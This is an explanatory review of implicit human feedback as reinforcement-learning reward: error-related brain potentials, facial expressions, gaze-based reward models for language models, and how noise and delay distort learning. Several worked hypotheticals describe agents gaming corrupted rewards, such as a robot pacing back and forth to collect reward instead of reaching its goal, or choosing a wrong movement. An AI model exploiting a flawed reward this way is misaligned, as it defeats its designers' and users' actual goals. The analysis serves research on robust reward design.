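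The researchers labelled the recordings by comparing each action with the choices of ten nearly optimal policies and averaging the differences. Using ten policies avoids penalising an agent for landing the spacecraft in an unusual but good way. Once an agent began to fail, the rest of that attempt counted as poor performance. The decoder summarised a few seconds of signal at a time by its average, slope and similar statistics.

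A small neural network scored 76.7% at distinguishing good from poor performance and 72.2% at distinguishing good, poor and very bad. The small drop is encouraging because a graded reward is more informative than the yes-or-no output of most ErrP decoders. The network was weakest on the middle category. When the researchers reduced the statistics to three, one network's F1 score rose from 72% to 86.3%. That gain could be partly luck if they chose the three by comparing scores on the same data.

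Santaniello and colleagues report that most of their models generalised poorly to new people and tasks, but give no figures. If a decoder works only after training on its user, every user would need to record a labelled session. The decoder may also be detecting effort rather than a judgement of performance, because a person who steers the spacecraft herself has to work harder when it is about to crash. People who only watched were told to reflect on how the agent was doing, so their evaluation was deliberate, like that of Iturrate's volunteers. No agent has learned from these recordings. The researchers present the decoder as the first step of a system they call NEURO-LOOP and plan to use it for live training later.

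### Readers' eye movements and language models

Researchers have also proposed bodily signals as feedback for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For a preferred answer with score r₁ and a rejected one with score r₂, training minimises

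loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If they are the other way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

People's choices between answers are explicit feedback, but they don't show how the person read the answers. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) tried to add this information with a method called GazeReward. It gives the reward model the text together with numbers for each word, such as the total time a reader spends looking at it or the length of the first look. The method either adds these numbers to the model's internal representation of each word or places them before the text.

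The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. OASST1 and HelpSteer2 are public collections of rated answers. The gaze columns show results for the best version of the method for each model.

| Reward model built on | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
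| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

Choosing the best version exaggerates the gains somewhat, but every version did better on average than the text-only model. The test sets are small, with 416 and 364 pairs, so the OASST1 gains amount to 18 to 25 pairs. On HelpSteer2 the text-only models were barely better than chance, so almost any method had a lot of room to improve on them.

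Because recording readers is expensive, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used programs to predict eye movements from the text of these answers instead of tracking anyone's eyes. The programs had been trained on recordings of people reading other material. The predicted gaze therefore doesn't reflect anyone's reaction to an answer, and is the same whether a reader would love it or hate it. It can still help, because it adds general knowledge about which words people tend to dwell on, and a small reward model may not learn this from a few thousand examples. Comparing it with shuffled gaze values would show how much of the gain depends on that knowledge and how much comes from giving the model extra inputs to adjust.

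Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method. Readers take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, mostly to its right in English. Lee and colleagues therefore spread the predicted reading time of each word, or piece of a word, over its neighbours. A neighbour at distance d gets a share proportional to

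exp(−d² / 2σ²),

with separate values of σ for left and right that the reward model learns during training. In the most accurate version on OASST1, these averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. The next word to the right then gets 96% as much as the word itself, and the one to the left 46%.

This raised accuracy for Llama 3 8B from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1, and from 65.7% to 74.2% on a third collection, UltraFeedback. The lower figures come from a model that received predicted gaze without the spreading, so the gains do not measure the benefit of gaze over text alone. The resemblance to human reading explains little of the gain. Spreading the time equally to both sides still gave 74.2% on OASST1, and on HelpSteer2 the model learned to spread it further to the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading also smooths out errors in the predicted reading times, which would help even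 if the pattern were unrealistic.

Neither of these projects used its reward model to train a language model. According to Lee and colleagues, however, Kiegeland and colleagues used human eye-tracking data in 2024 as direct feedback for tuning a language model, and Galliamov and colleagues found in 2025 that gaze features can make training more efficient without reducing performance. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that Kiegeland's method was limited to controlling the sentiment of a text.

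Even real eye movements would not show whether a reader approves. A person may linger on a sentence because it is helpful, confusing or wrong. A reward model can learn which of these reasons is most common in its training data, but only by using explicit choices as labels.

### Reinforcement learning from the human brain

A proposal from 2026 would record the people who rate the answers. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, calls it reinforcement learning from human brain. Raters would wear an EEG headset or lie in a magnetic resonance scanner while they judged a language model's answers. Software would turn activity in brain regions associated with reward and value into a single number, B. The language model would then learn to maximise the average of

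r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the question, y is the answer and r is the ordinary reward model's score. The last term penalizes moving too far from the original model. In it, π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model does. The designer chooses the weights α and β.

If two answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and brain signals of −0.2 and 0.4, their totals with α = 0.5, ignoring the penalty, are 0.9 and 1.0, so the brain signal reverses the preference the raters expressed. Donoso describes the paper as theoretical and does not test whether such a reversal would be an improvement. A more cautious version in the same paper uses signs of confidence in the brain only to weight each rating. Heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and facial muscle activity could provide further signals of stress,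 surprise or effort.

Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, expects that adding EEG to rating sessions would cost little. But some of the regions he names, such as the ventral striatum, are deep in the brain, where EEG mostly can't record them, though a scanner can. He also acknowledges that activity in a region is uncertain evidence of a particular mental process, since one region can take part in several. He cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues as early experimental support. It used EEG signals to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation, which is a narrower task than answering questions, and it did not test the formula above.

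A language model in training also produces far more answers than raters could read. Donoso therefore allows B to come from a program that predicts brain activity, and suggests starting with existing programs before collecting new recordings. The reward would then be calculated from the text, as in GazeReward, without anyone reacting to the answer.

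## What a reaction is evidence of

A reaction is useful as reward only if it indicates how well the agent did. To treat a person's smile as evidence that a robot did well, a designer has to assume that the person was reacting to the robot, that she was reacting to the action the program is about to reward, that her smile expressed approval, and that she judged the action correctly. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others hold.

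### From a smile to a good action

People react to the recording equipment as well as to the robot. In a pilot for *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) noticed that many people felt awkward when they first looked into the camera, and either laughed with embarrassment or said little. They therefore added a second question and used only its answers as examples of a neutral face. A robot that started learning as soon as its camera came on would have counted the embarrassed laughter as reward.

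A reaction to the robot may still concern something other than the action that the program rewards. In *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a robot arm that poured orange juice into a cup or spilled it on the table. The arm moved the same way in every video, and only the amount of juice in its container differed. A program that attributed the viewers' reactions to the arm's movement would both reward and punish the same movement. Welke and colleagues also describe a study by Salazar-Gomez and colleagues in which a robot changed its choice of object whenever the decoder reported an ErrP. After a false alarm, the robot abandoned a correct choice, and this new mistake could produce another ErrP. The system did significantly better when it took these second responses into account.

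Observers can also misjudge what they see, because a learner's best move can look like a mistake. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, Iturrate's group built a cursor system that had to learn both the target and the meaning of the observer's brain signals, without calibration. It made some moves to find out what a signal meant rather than to approach the target, and the group suspected that these moves confused the eight participants.

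Some of these failures slow learning, while others teach the robot the wrong thing. Suppose a person smiles after 50% of a robot's good actions and 10% of its bad ones, and both kinds are equally common. After a smile, the probability that the action was good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. If the person is thinking about something else half the time, and then smiles at a rate of 30% whatever the robot does, the overall rates become 40% and 20%, and the probability drops to 0.67. The robot can make up for this by collecting more smiles. But if the person regularly smiles at the robot's mistakes, or regularly takes good actions for bad ones, more data will only make the robot more certain of the wrong conclusion.

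### Facial expressions and emotions

Systems that give fixed rewards for recognised emotions rely on the idea that a face reveals what a person feels. *When You're Smiling* traces this idea to Darwin's 1872 book on emotional expression. In this view, each emotion has a typical set of facial movements, and people depart from it because of culture, social rules about what to show, or an effort to hide their feelings. According to *From seeing to showing*, the psychologist Paul Ekman later argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise the expressions of a few basic emotions.

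Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but that the link is too weak, and varies too much between situations, people and cultures, for anyone to identify an emotion from a face. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl at other times.

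For example, a robot's owner might be angry after 10% of its actions and scowl after a quarter of those. She might also scowl after 5% of the others, because she is thinking or squinting at the light. The probability that a scowl means anger is then

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.36.

A scowl is evidence of anger, since it more than triples the probability, but a program that counted every scowl as anger would be wrong nearly two times in three. The absence of a scowl is only weak evidence against anger, because it lowers the probability from 10% to 8%.

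Smiles may be better evidence of emotion than scowls. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyses photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. However, actors want an audience to understand them, while someone watching a robot may not care about being understood.

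Some theories do not link whole expressions to emotions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which single facial movements result from a person's assessment of an event. If this is right, facial action units should be better inputs for a learning program than emotion labels, because the program needs information about how the person assessed the event.

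Crivelli and Fridlund treat facial displays as tools for influencing other people. As Cui and colleagues describe this account, displays help to regulate an interaction and signal what a person may do next, so their meaning depends on the context and the person. A smile at a clumsy robot might then be encouragement to try again. People also smile when they are alone, which the account can explain if they may be directing their expressions at an imagined audience. In an experiment by Fridlund that Hoque and colleagues cite, people watching a pleasant video smiled as much when they believed friends were watching it in another room as when the friends were with them. A smile directed at an imagined audience can still be implicit feedback, since the person isn't trying to teach the robot, but her expression in response to the same mistake could differ depending on whom she has in mind.

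### Smiling in frustration

Hoque and colleagues compared acted frustration with real frustration. They asked 15 people to describe a frustrating experience to a computer character and to show their frustration. Close to 90% did not smile. They then frustrated 27 other people, who thought they were testing a web form. The form kept rejecting their answers, blocked copying, and included nearly unsolvable picture puzzles at the end. Participants then had to explain to the camera why they, unlike most people, had not finished within two minutes. Three participants had guessed the purpose. Of the other 24, close to 90% smiled, although they reported significant frustration.

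The participants were alone in the room, but they were giving feedback to researchers through a camera, so some of their smiles may have been polite. Hoque and colleagues also suggest that people smile to cope with a bad situation. Politeness can't easily explain every smile, because some participants smiled while still filling out the form.

Five standard classifiers labeled recordings as frustration, delight or neutral. Their accuracy averaged 82% on the acted recordings and 42% on the natural ones, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 38%. Success with acted expressions is therefore weak evidence that a system can interpret natural ones.

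Ten people then watched 34 silent clips of smiles, 20 from people filling in the frustrating form and 14 from people watching a video of a laughing baby. They recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones, which is close to chance. These figures imply that about 44% of the smiles they called delighted were frustrated. If their judgements had served as reward, that share of the positive rewards would have gone to a program that was annoying its user.

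A classifier that tracked the strength of each smile over time was 92% accurate and recognised all the frustrated smiles, so the faces evidently contained information that the human labellers missed. But 34 clips are very few, and the classifier may have relied on their length, because it padded short clips with zeros. Frustrated smiles lasted about 7 seconds on average, compared with 14 for delighted ones. This difference could come from the tasks, because a funny video gives people a reason to keep smiling. A simpler classifier that averaged its measurements over each clip, and so could not use length in this way, still scored 85%.

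### Learning from outcomes instead of emotions

A designer can avoid naming emotions. Cui and colleagues' system, EMPATHIC, learns directly which facial movements accompany which rewards. If people smile when the taxi hits a parked car, the network can learn that this kind of smile predicts a low reward. This approach needs a stable statistical link between faces and outcomes, which the evidence of Barrett and colleagues does not rule out. Cui and colleagues warn against treating the network's output as a description of the person.

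The link between people's facial reactions and the ranking of the objects was real but far from perfect. In the live test with new people, the ranking judged most probable at the end led to optimal driving in seven of ten sessions. When the researchers themselves tried to rank the objects from the faces, they did not do much better than guessing on average.

The network also receives no information about the task, which is why Cui and colleagues could move it from the taxi to a robot arm. But if the meaning of a smile depends on the situation, the network can only learn the average meaning across situations. If successes and failures are equally common in two games, for example, 80% of smiles might follow a success in an easy game but only 40% in a frustrating one. A network trained on equal numbers of smiles from both games would treat every smile as 60% likely to indicate success. That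 is too low for the easy game, and in the frustrating game the network would treat smiles as evidence of success when they are actually evidence of failure.

Outcome labels do not guarantee that the other assumptions hold either. The observers only watched the taxi and shared in its earnings, so they had good reason to react to it and to want what the task rewarded. A robot's owner may be cooking or talking on the phone, and nobody has tied what she wants to a known reward.

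### Does an ErrP mean "bad" or "unexpected"?

Most mistakes are unexpected as well as bad, so it is hard to tell which of the two an ErrP reflects. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, review evidence that links ErrPs to prediction errors, that is, to the difference between the actual result and the expected one:

δ = r − E.

Let a correct move be worth r = 1 and a wrong one r = −1. An observer who expects a device to be right 80% of the time expects a reward of E = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The difference δ = r − E is then −1.6 for a wrong move and 0.4 for a correct one. The ErrP might respond to a bad result (negative r), to surprise in either direction (large δ of either sign), or only to a result that is worse than expected (negative δ). All three accounts predict a clear ErrP after this device's mistakes. Calibration usually has an error rate of about 20%, so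 it can't distinguish between these accounts.

The accounts differ for an observer who expects the device to be right only 20% of the time, which makes E = −0.6.

| Move | δ | ErrP if it marks badness | ErrP if it marks surprise | ErrP if it marks "worse than expected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but surprising | 1.6 | None | Strong | None |
| Bad but expected | −0.4 | Strong | Weak | Weak |

For example, an arm that usually drops things might catch a falling cup. If ErrPs mark surprise, the program punishes the arm for the catch. When the arm then drops a plate, as everyone expected, the ErrP may be too weak to detect, and a program that rewards every action without a detected ErrP would reward the drop.

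Researchers have tested the surprise account by making errors more common. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe two such experiments, with error rates of 50% and 40%. Both found ErrPs similar to those at lower error rates, but smaller. If surprise alone caused the ErrP, it should have disappeared at 50%, when both results are equally likely. The smaller size suggests that expectation still matters and fits the "worse than expected" account, in which δ after an error shrinks from −1.6 to −1. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that rarity alone can't explain ErrPs and that the meaning of the event seems to matter more. In the robot videos of Welke and colleagues, 40 to 50% of the actions were errors, and a decoder could still distinguish them from correct actions for most participants, though often only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence, because juice on a table looks different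 from juice in a cup, and the decoder may have detected a response to that visual difference.

Errors were not the usual result in any of these tests. *Error effects in anterior cingulate cortex reverse when error likelihood is high* (Jessup, Busemeyer and Brown, 2010), which Chavarriaga and colleagues cite, did examine that case. Researchers believe that ErrPs originate in the anterior cingulate cortex. Errors were also the usual result in Iturrate's 2010 experiment with a virtual arm, making up 80% of the movements, according to a table by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues. The decoder worked, but it may have learned to recognise people's surprise at a rare correct movement. Such a decoder would become less reliable as the arm improved and correct movements became common.

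Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues write that the function of the ErrP's components is still not fully understood, and suspect that engineers ignore the question because their applications work without an answer. Ignoring it is reasonable while a device's error rate stays the same, but the error rate changes as the device learns.

### How bad was the mistake?

An agent also needs information about which mistakes matter most. Iturrate's 2010 decoder distinguished large errors from small ones about 70% of the time for one participant and 60% for the other. It also distinguished leftward errors from rightward ones about 90% of the time for one and over 80% for the other, so it may have partly detected where the arm went rather than how serious the error was.

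Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe two failed attempts to infer the size of an error from the brain's response. In one, Iturrate's group told four people which coloured areas counted as small and large errors for a robot arm. The decoder separated errors from correct actions with 80% accuracy but could not separate small errors from large ones. In the other, Spüler and Niethammer made a cursor deviate by 45, 90 or 180 degrees, and larger deviations did not produce larger responses. They suggest that smaller angles might give a different result. The size of an ErrP also depends on attention. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that people tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they watch a device than when they control it, so a weak response may mean that the mistake was minor or that the person was paying little attention.

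Unreliable grading removes most of the benefit of a graded reward. The 2010 system gave −1 for a large error and −0.5 for a small one. If a decoder recognises every error but judges its size correctly only 60% of the time, the average reward is −0.8 for large errors and −0.7 for small ones. The difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1.

Most ErrP systems use only the sign. This works when all errors are about equally bad, as on Iturrate's grids, where a wrong move takes the device one step away from the target. It fails when the agent has to choose between mistakes of different severity. Suppose a robot can clear a table by a route that bumps three chairs or one that breaks a glass. If the owner values a bump at −1 and a broken glass at −10, the routes are worth −3 and −10. With a reward of −1 for every error, they score −3 and −1, so the robot breaks the glass. The reward r = 1 −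 p from the 2025 robot-arm study is graded, but p is the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error. A trivial mistake with a clear brain response can therefore get a lower reward than a serious one with a faint response.

### Changing expectations

As an agent improves, its observer expects more of it. If her reactions follow δ, the same action then draws a different reaction. When she expects the agent to be right 20% of the time, a correct move gives δ = 1.6 and a wrong one gives −0.4. When she expects it to be right 90% of the time, E is 0.8, and the values are 0.2 and −1.8. The correct move is just as good as before but brings an eighth of the reward. A program that treats reactions as a fixed reward would lower its estimate of the move, and might switch to an equally good or slightly worse one that the observer is not yet used to.

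If the program had the value of E, the observer's expectation, it could correct for this by adding E back to δ. The correct move would then be worth 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 at the start and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 later. But cameras and electrodes don't measure E directly, so the program would have to estimate it from what the observer has seen the agent do. It would also have to convert the reaction into the same units as the reward.

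Cui and colleagues did not model changing expectations, and suggest that doing so might improve learning. Their network could not have learned much about such changes from its training recordings, because the taxi in them kept switching goals at random and never got better. Decoding accuracy stayed stable in Iturrate's 2015 experiments, which is somewhat reassuring for ErrPs, but those volunteers were told to judge every move, and that probably kept their standards steady. Someone who uses a robot every day has no such instructions, and may stop reacting to things it reliably does well.

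## Noise and delay in the reward signal

Even if a person judges every action correctly and reacts to each one, the agent receives only a decoder's estimate of the reaction. That estimate is sometimes wrong, and it may arrive after the agent has taken another action.

### How decoding errors change the reward

Most of the ErrP systems described above use a simple reward: −1 if the decoder reports an error and +1 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the decoder detects an error after a wrong action, and q the probability that it recognises a correct action as correct. The average rewards are

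correct action: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

wrong action: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

and the gap between them is

(2q − 1) − (1 − 2p) = 2(p + q − 1).

A perfect decoder produces a gap of 2 between the average rewards for correct and wrong actions. If p and q, the decoder's accuracies on the two kinds of action, are both 0.74, close to the overall accuracy in the 2015 reaching experiments, correct actions earn 0.48 on average and wrong ones −0.48, a gap of 0.96. The gap disappears when p + q = 1, which is a balanced accuracy of 50%. Iturrate and colleagues therefore call above-chance decoding a necessary condition for learning. It is also sufficient for a single choice between a right and a wrong action, because the right action has the higher average reward and enough repetitions will reveal it.

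The number of repetitions can be small. Say a device tries the same action five times and the program follows the majority of the five readings. If each reading is right 74% of the time, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.74³ × 0.26² + 5 × 0.74⁴ × 0.26 + 0.74⁵ = 0.89.

Q-learning's running estimate reduces the effect of decoding errors much as voting does. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, decoding errors make each estimate fluctuate by about 0.2 around its average, which is small compared with a gap of 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.5, the fluctuation is about 0.5, and the program will prefer the wrong action much more often. Both calculations assume that decoding errors are independent. If a person always blinks when the arm moves left, and the decoder mistakes the blink for an ErrP, all five readings may be wrong.

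A single report becomes less trustworthy as the device improves. When only 5% of actions are wrong, the share of reported errors that are real is

(0.05 × 0.74) / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.26) = 0.13.

At the 20% error rate typical of calibration, the share is 42%. A robot that reverses its choice whenever the decoder reports an error would therefore do more harm as its choices improved. A program that averages the reports for each action is safer, because p + q − 1 doesn't depend on how common errors are. But p and q may change if people react differently to rare errors.

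In 2018, Schiatti and colleagues tested how ErrP decoding accuracy affects a robot's learning. As Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe the study, the robot moved among 25 positions on a grid. It first learned routes to two possible targets, using information about their location and ErrPs, and then had to work out which target the person wanted. The reward was 0 when an error was detected and 1 otherwise. In simulations with decoding accuracies of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, adding ErrPs cut the first attempt at a route from 80 steps to 20. Even at the lowest accuracy, learning was more efficient than without ErrPs. Once the robot had learned the routes, it reached the person's target in 3 to 5 steps with perfect decoding, 7 steps at 0.8 accuracy and 15 at 0.6.

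Eight people then took part in a live test. Four received feedback through touch as well as sight, but the decoder was right 59 to 60% of the time in both groups. The robot pursued the correct target in 60 to 80% of its steps, roughly matching the simulation at 0.6. This is encouraging for weak decoders, but the robot only had to choose between two targets, and other information helped it learn the routes.

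### When above-chance decoding is not enough

If r is the true reward, +1 or −1, the average decoded reward is

(p + q − 1) r + (q − p).

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Adding q − p to the reward at every step doesn't either if all policies take the same number of steps, but it can if the agent's behaviour determines when the task ends.

For example, a robot has to walk to a target, and the task ends when it arrives. A detour of one step away and one step back has a true reward of −1 + 1 = 0. With a decoder that misses half of all errors but rarely raises a false alarm (p = 0.5, q = 0.9), the average reward is 0 for the step away and 0.8 for the step back. Without discounting, the robot can collect more and more reward by pacing back and forth instead of arriving, even though the decoder's balanced accuracy is 70%, well above chance.

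Noise that depends on the situation can mislead the agent even when the number of steps is fixed. Suppose a robot arm can make either a fast, correct movement or a slow, wrong one. The fast movement startles people, and the decoder often mistakes this for an ErrP, so q is only 0.55 and the average reward is 0.1. The slow movement's error is hard to notice, so p is 0.3 and the average reward is 0.4. The agent therefore learns to make the wrong movement, and more data only reinforces this error. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) cites a proof by Everitt and colleagues that corrupted rewards can mislead any agent if there are no assumptions about the corruption.

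With more than two levels of reward, noise can change which policy is optimal even if the error rates for each level are the same everywhere. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes this point with a model that divides the range of rewards into intervals and gives each interval a probability of turning into each other one. The owner in the earlier example values a bump at −1 and a broken glass at −10. If the decoder mistakes 45% of bumps for breakages, a bump averages −5.05. If it also scores half of all breakages as +1, a breakage averages −4.5, and the robot learns to break the glass.

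Wrong rewards can also arise when a sensor misreads the person's gesture, even if the decoder works correctly. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) examines robots that learn the meaning of hand gestures from ErrPs. Suppose a person signals "left", the sensor records "right", and the robot moves right. The person sees a mistake and produces an ErrP, which the decoder detects, so the robot learns that the "right" gesture does not mean it should move right. If the decoder had missed the ErrP, the two errors would have cancelled out and the robot would have learned the correct pairing. Improving the decoder alone therefore doesn't always improve what the robot learns.

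### Correcting the reward

If a designer has measured p and q, the program can correct for unequal error rates. Wang, Liu and Li replace each decoded reward with a new value, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. For rewards of +1 and −1, their formula becomes

after a reading of +1: (1 + p − q) / (p + q − 1)

after a reading of −1: −(1 + q − p) / (p + q − 1).

For the decoder with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the new values are 1.5 and −3.5. Correct actions then average 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1 and wrong ones 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = −1, so the robot no longer gains reward from detours. If p and q are equal, the correction only multiplies all rewards by the same number, which does not change the best policy.

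With more levels of reward, the probabilities form a *confusion matrix* C, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the decoder reads reward i as reward j. The corrected rewards are C⁻¹R, where R lists the true values. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these rewards converges to the best policy if C is known and invertible and the noise is the same in every state. The correction wouldn't help with the startling arm, because the error rates there differ between movements.

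The corrected rewards also vary more from one reading to the next, so the program needs more data. According to Wang and colleagues, with two levels of reward, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to 1/(p + q − 1)². That factor is 4.3 when p and q are 0.74, 25 when they are 0.60, and 69 when they are 0.56. This increase may help explain why about 1,000 labels were enough for Akinola's navigating robot with decoders that were right at least 60% of the time, but not with decoders that were right 56% and 57% of the time.

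Wang and colleagues tested the correction on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps, with a reward of +1 per step. They changed a fraction of these rewards, called the noise rate, to −1. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table, kept the pole up for 187 steps at a noise rate of 0.1 and 173 at 0.3, but only 17 at 0.7. At 0.7, the average reward per step is −0.4, so the program does best by dropping the pole quickly. With corrected rewards, it kept the pole up for 186 steps at the same noise rate.

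If nobody has measured the error rates, the program can estimate them. It collects repeated readings for each action in each state, takes the most common reading as the true reward, and counts how often the other readings differ from it. This works only if the true reward for an action never varies and the most common reading is correct. The second condition is stricter than above-chance decoding. With p = 0.5, the vote would classify about half of the wrong actions as correct. With 70% of rewards flipped in CartPole, a plain vote would choose −1, so the good score of 189 that Wang and colleagues report for that case with estimated rates presumably required other information about which reading to trust.

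On five Atari games with a noise rate of 0.3, corrections based on estimated noise rates raised scores by 81% on average, but scores on two of the games were no better than with the noisy rewards. An ErrP system could avoid most of the estimation problem, since calibration already includes actions researchers know to be right or wrong. They would still have to check whether the error rates measured in calibration hold during learning.

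### How late reactions arrive

ErrPs are the fastest of the reactions covered here. In Iturrate's reaching experiments, the main peaks came about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the device began to move. The timing of the peaks depends on the task. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that in the 2017 gesture experiment, the positive peak came at 332 milliseconds with the real arm and 504 milliseconds with the simulated one. The researchers attributed the difference to how fast each arm carried out its actions.

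Facial reactions are slower and less regular. In Cui and colleagues' recordings, the taxi's pickups and collisions were most common about 1.5 seconds before a frown or nod began. Across all gestures, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Observers could react early because they could see where the taxi was heading.

Skin conductance takes seconds to respond because sweat has to reach the skin. Blood flow in the brain lags brain activity by about 5 to 7 seconds, as Santaniello and colleagues note. A robot that acts once a second would take several more actions before either signal reached the program.

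### Crediting the right action

A late reaction causes trouble if the program assigns it to whatever the agent did last. Say every action draws one correctly decoded reaction, which arrives during the same step with probability 0.3, one step later with probability 0.6 and two steps later with probability 0.1. A robot makes one mistake in a series of good moves and corrects it with the next. The reactions that arrive during the mistake mostly concern the good moves before it, so their average is

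0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

The reactions during the corrective move average

0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.2.

The program therefore rewards the mistake and punishes the correction, even though the decoder made no errors. Repeating the same sequence doesn't help, because the mistake always comes just before the correction.

The simplest remedy is to slow the agent down, though a robot in traffic or a kitchen can't always wait. In Xu and colleagues' games, the agent acted only once every 1.5 seconds, which left enough time for the ErrP to end before the next move.

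Another remedy is to use a fixed window around each event. The window Cui and colleagues used for the taxi started at the event, so it excluded reactions that ended before the taxi hit something. When two collisions happen in quick succession, their windows also share much of the same video, so the network receives nearly the same facial footage for both.

A program can also spread each reaction over several recent actions, in proportion to how likely each delay is. If it divides every reaction in the example equally among the last three actions, the corrective move averages 0.53 and the mistake 0.33, so the correction now ranks slightly above the mistake. Each action's own reaction always counts towards its average, while the reactions to neighbouring actions vary between occasions and partly cancel out.

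*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with the delay probabilities used above. Simulated observers watched an agent in an 8-by-8 maze and a 5-by-5 taxi game and gave +1 if it moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. The learning program didn't have the true probabilities and treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. It trained one network on the game's own rewards and another on the observer's feedback, and combined the two by action biasing. The weight of the feedback shrank by 0.01% at every step, reaching 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps.

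In the maze, adding the feedback directly to the game's reward beat an ordinary DQN only when the feedback was not delayed. Arakawa and colleagues also varied how often the observer responded and, in other runs, ended the feedback after 30 games. Every method learned more slowly when feedback was less frequent, and a program that learned from feedback alone stopped improving once the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER performed best under these conditions because it could continue to learn from the game's rewards.

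A small robot car then learned in a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. The software counted a happy face as +1 and several negative expressions as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues report that the car learned well, but they offer only a video as evidence, with no measured comparison.

Poole and Lee doubt that the simulated observers represent real people, whose feedback tends to be too positive, depends on the agent's current policy and changes over time. The simulation also limited delays to two steps, and the program assumed exactly that range, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reaction arrives later than expected. On the other hand, the simulated observers judged moves by distance to the goal regardless of walls, so they would have punished necessary detours, a mistake that sensible people might avoid. In DQN-TAMER,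 the reward for reaching the goal could correct such errors.

### Detecting errors without a known start time

All these remedies depend on dividing the agent's behaviour into separate actions. When a robot moves continuously, the moment an error begins may be unknown. *Asynchronous detection of error potentials* explains that the decoder must then classify the EEG constantly, using a sliding window.

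The more often a decoder checks for mistakes, the more chances it has to raise a false alarm. A decoder that checks five times a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of its checks produces about three a minute. If the robot makes one real mistake a minute and the decoder finds 70% of them, fewer than one alarm in five is real. Requiring several positive checks in a row helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because neighbouring windows contain mostly the same signal and tend to be wrong together.

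In *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, Spüler and Niethammer studied people who steered a cursor around falling blocks. When the decoder had the time of the event, the best window of brain signal was from 200 to 900 milliseconds after it. Accuracy was about 65% for moments when the cursor went in the wrong direction and 75% for collisions. Without the event time, a shorter window, from 100 to 500 milliseconds, worked best. The strength of different frequencies in the signal also became much more useful than the voltage at particular moments. This is to be expected, since a decoder can make little use of a voltage peak 300 milliseconds after an event if it doesn't know when the event happened.

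*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) tested continuous ErrP detection in real time. Fifteen people moved a robot arm towards a target with their right hand. In 30% of the trials they suddenly lost control of the arm, and regained it if the decoder then detected an ErrP. The decoder had a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 86.8% (a false-alarm rate of 13.2%). If these rates apply to whole trials, about 69% of the detections in this experiment were correct. If only 5% of trials had contained an error, about 22% would have been correct.

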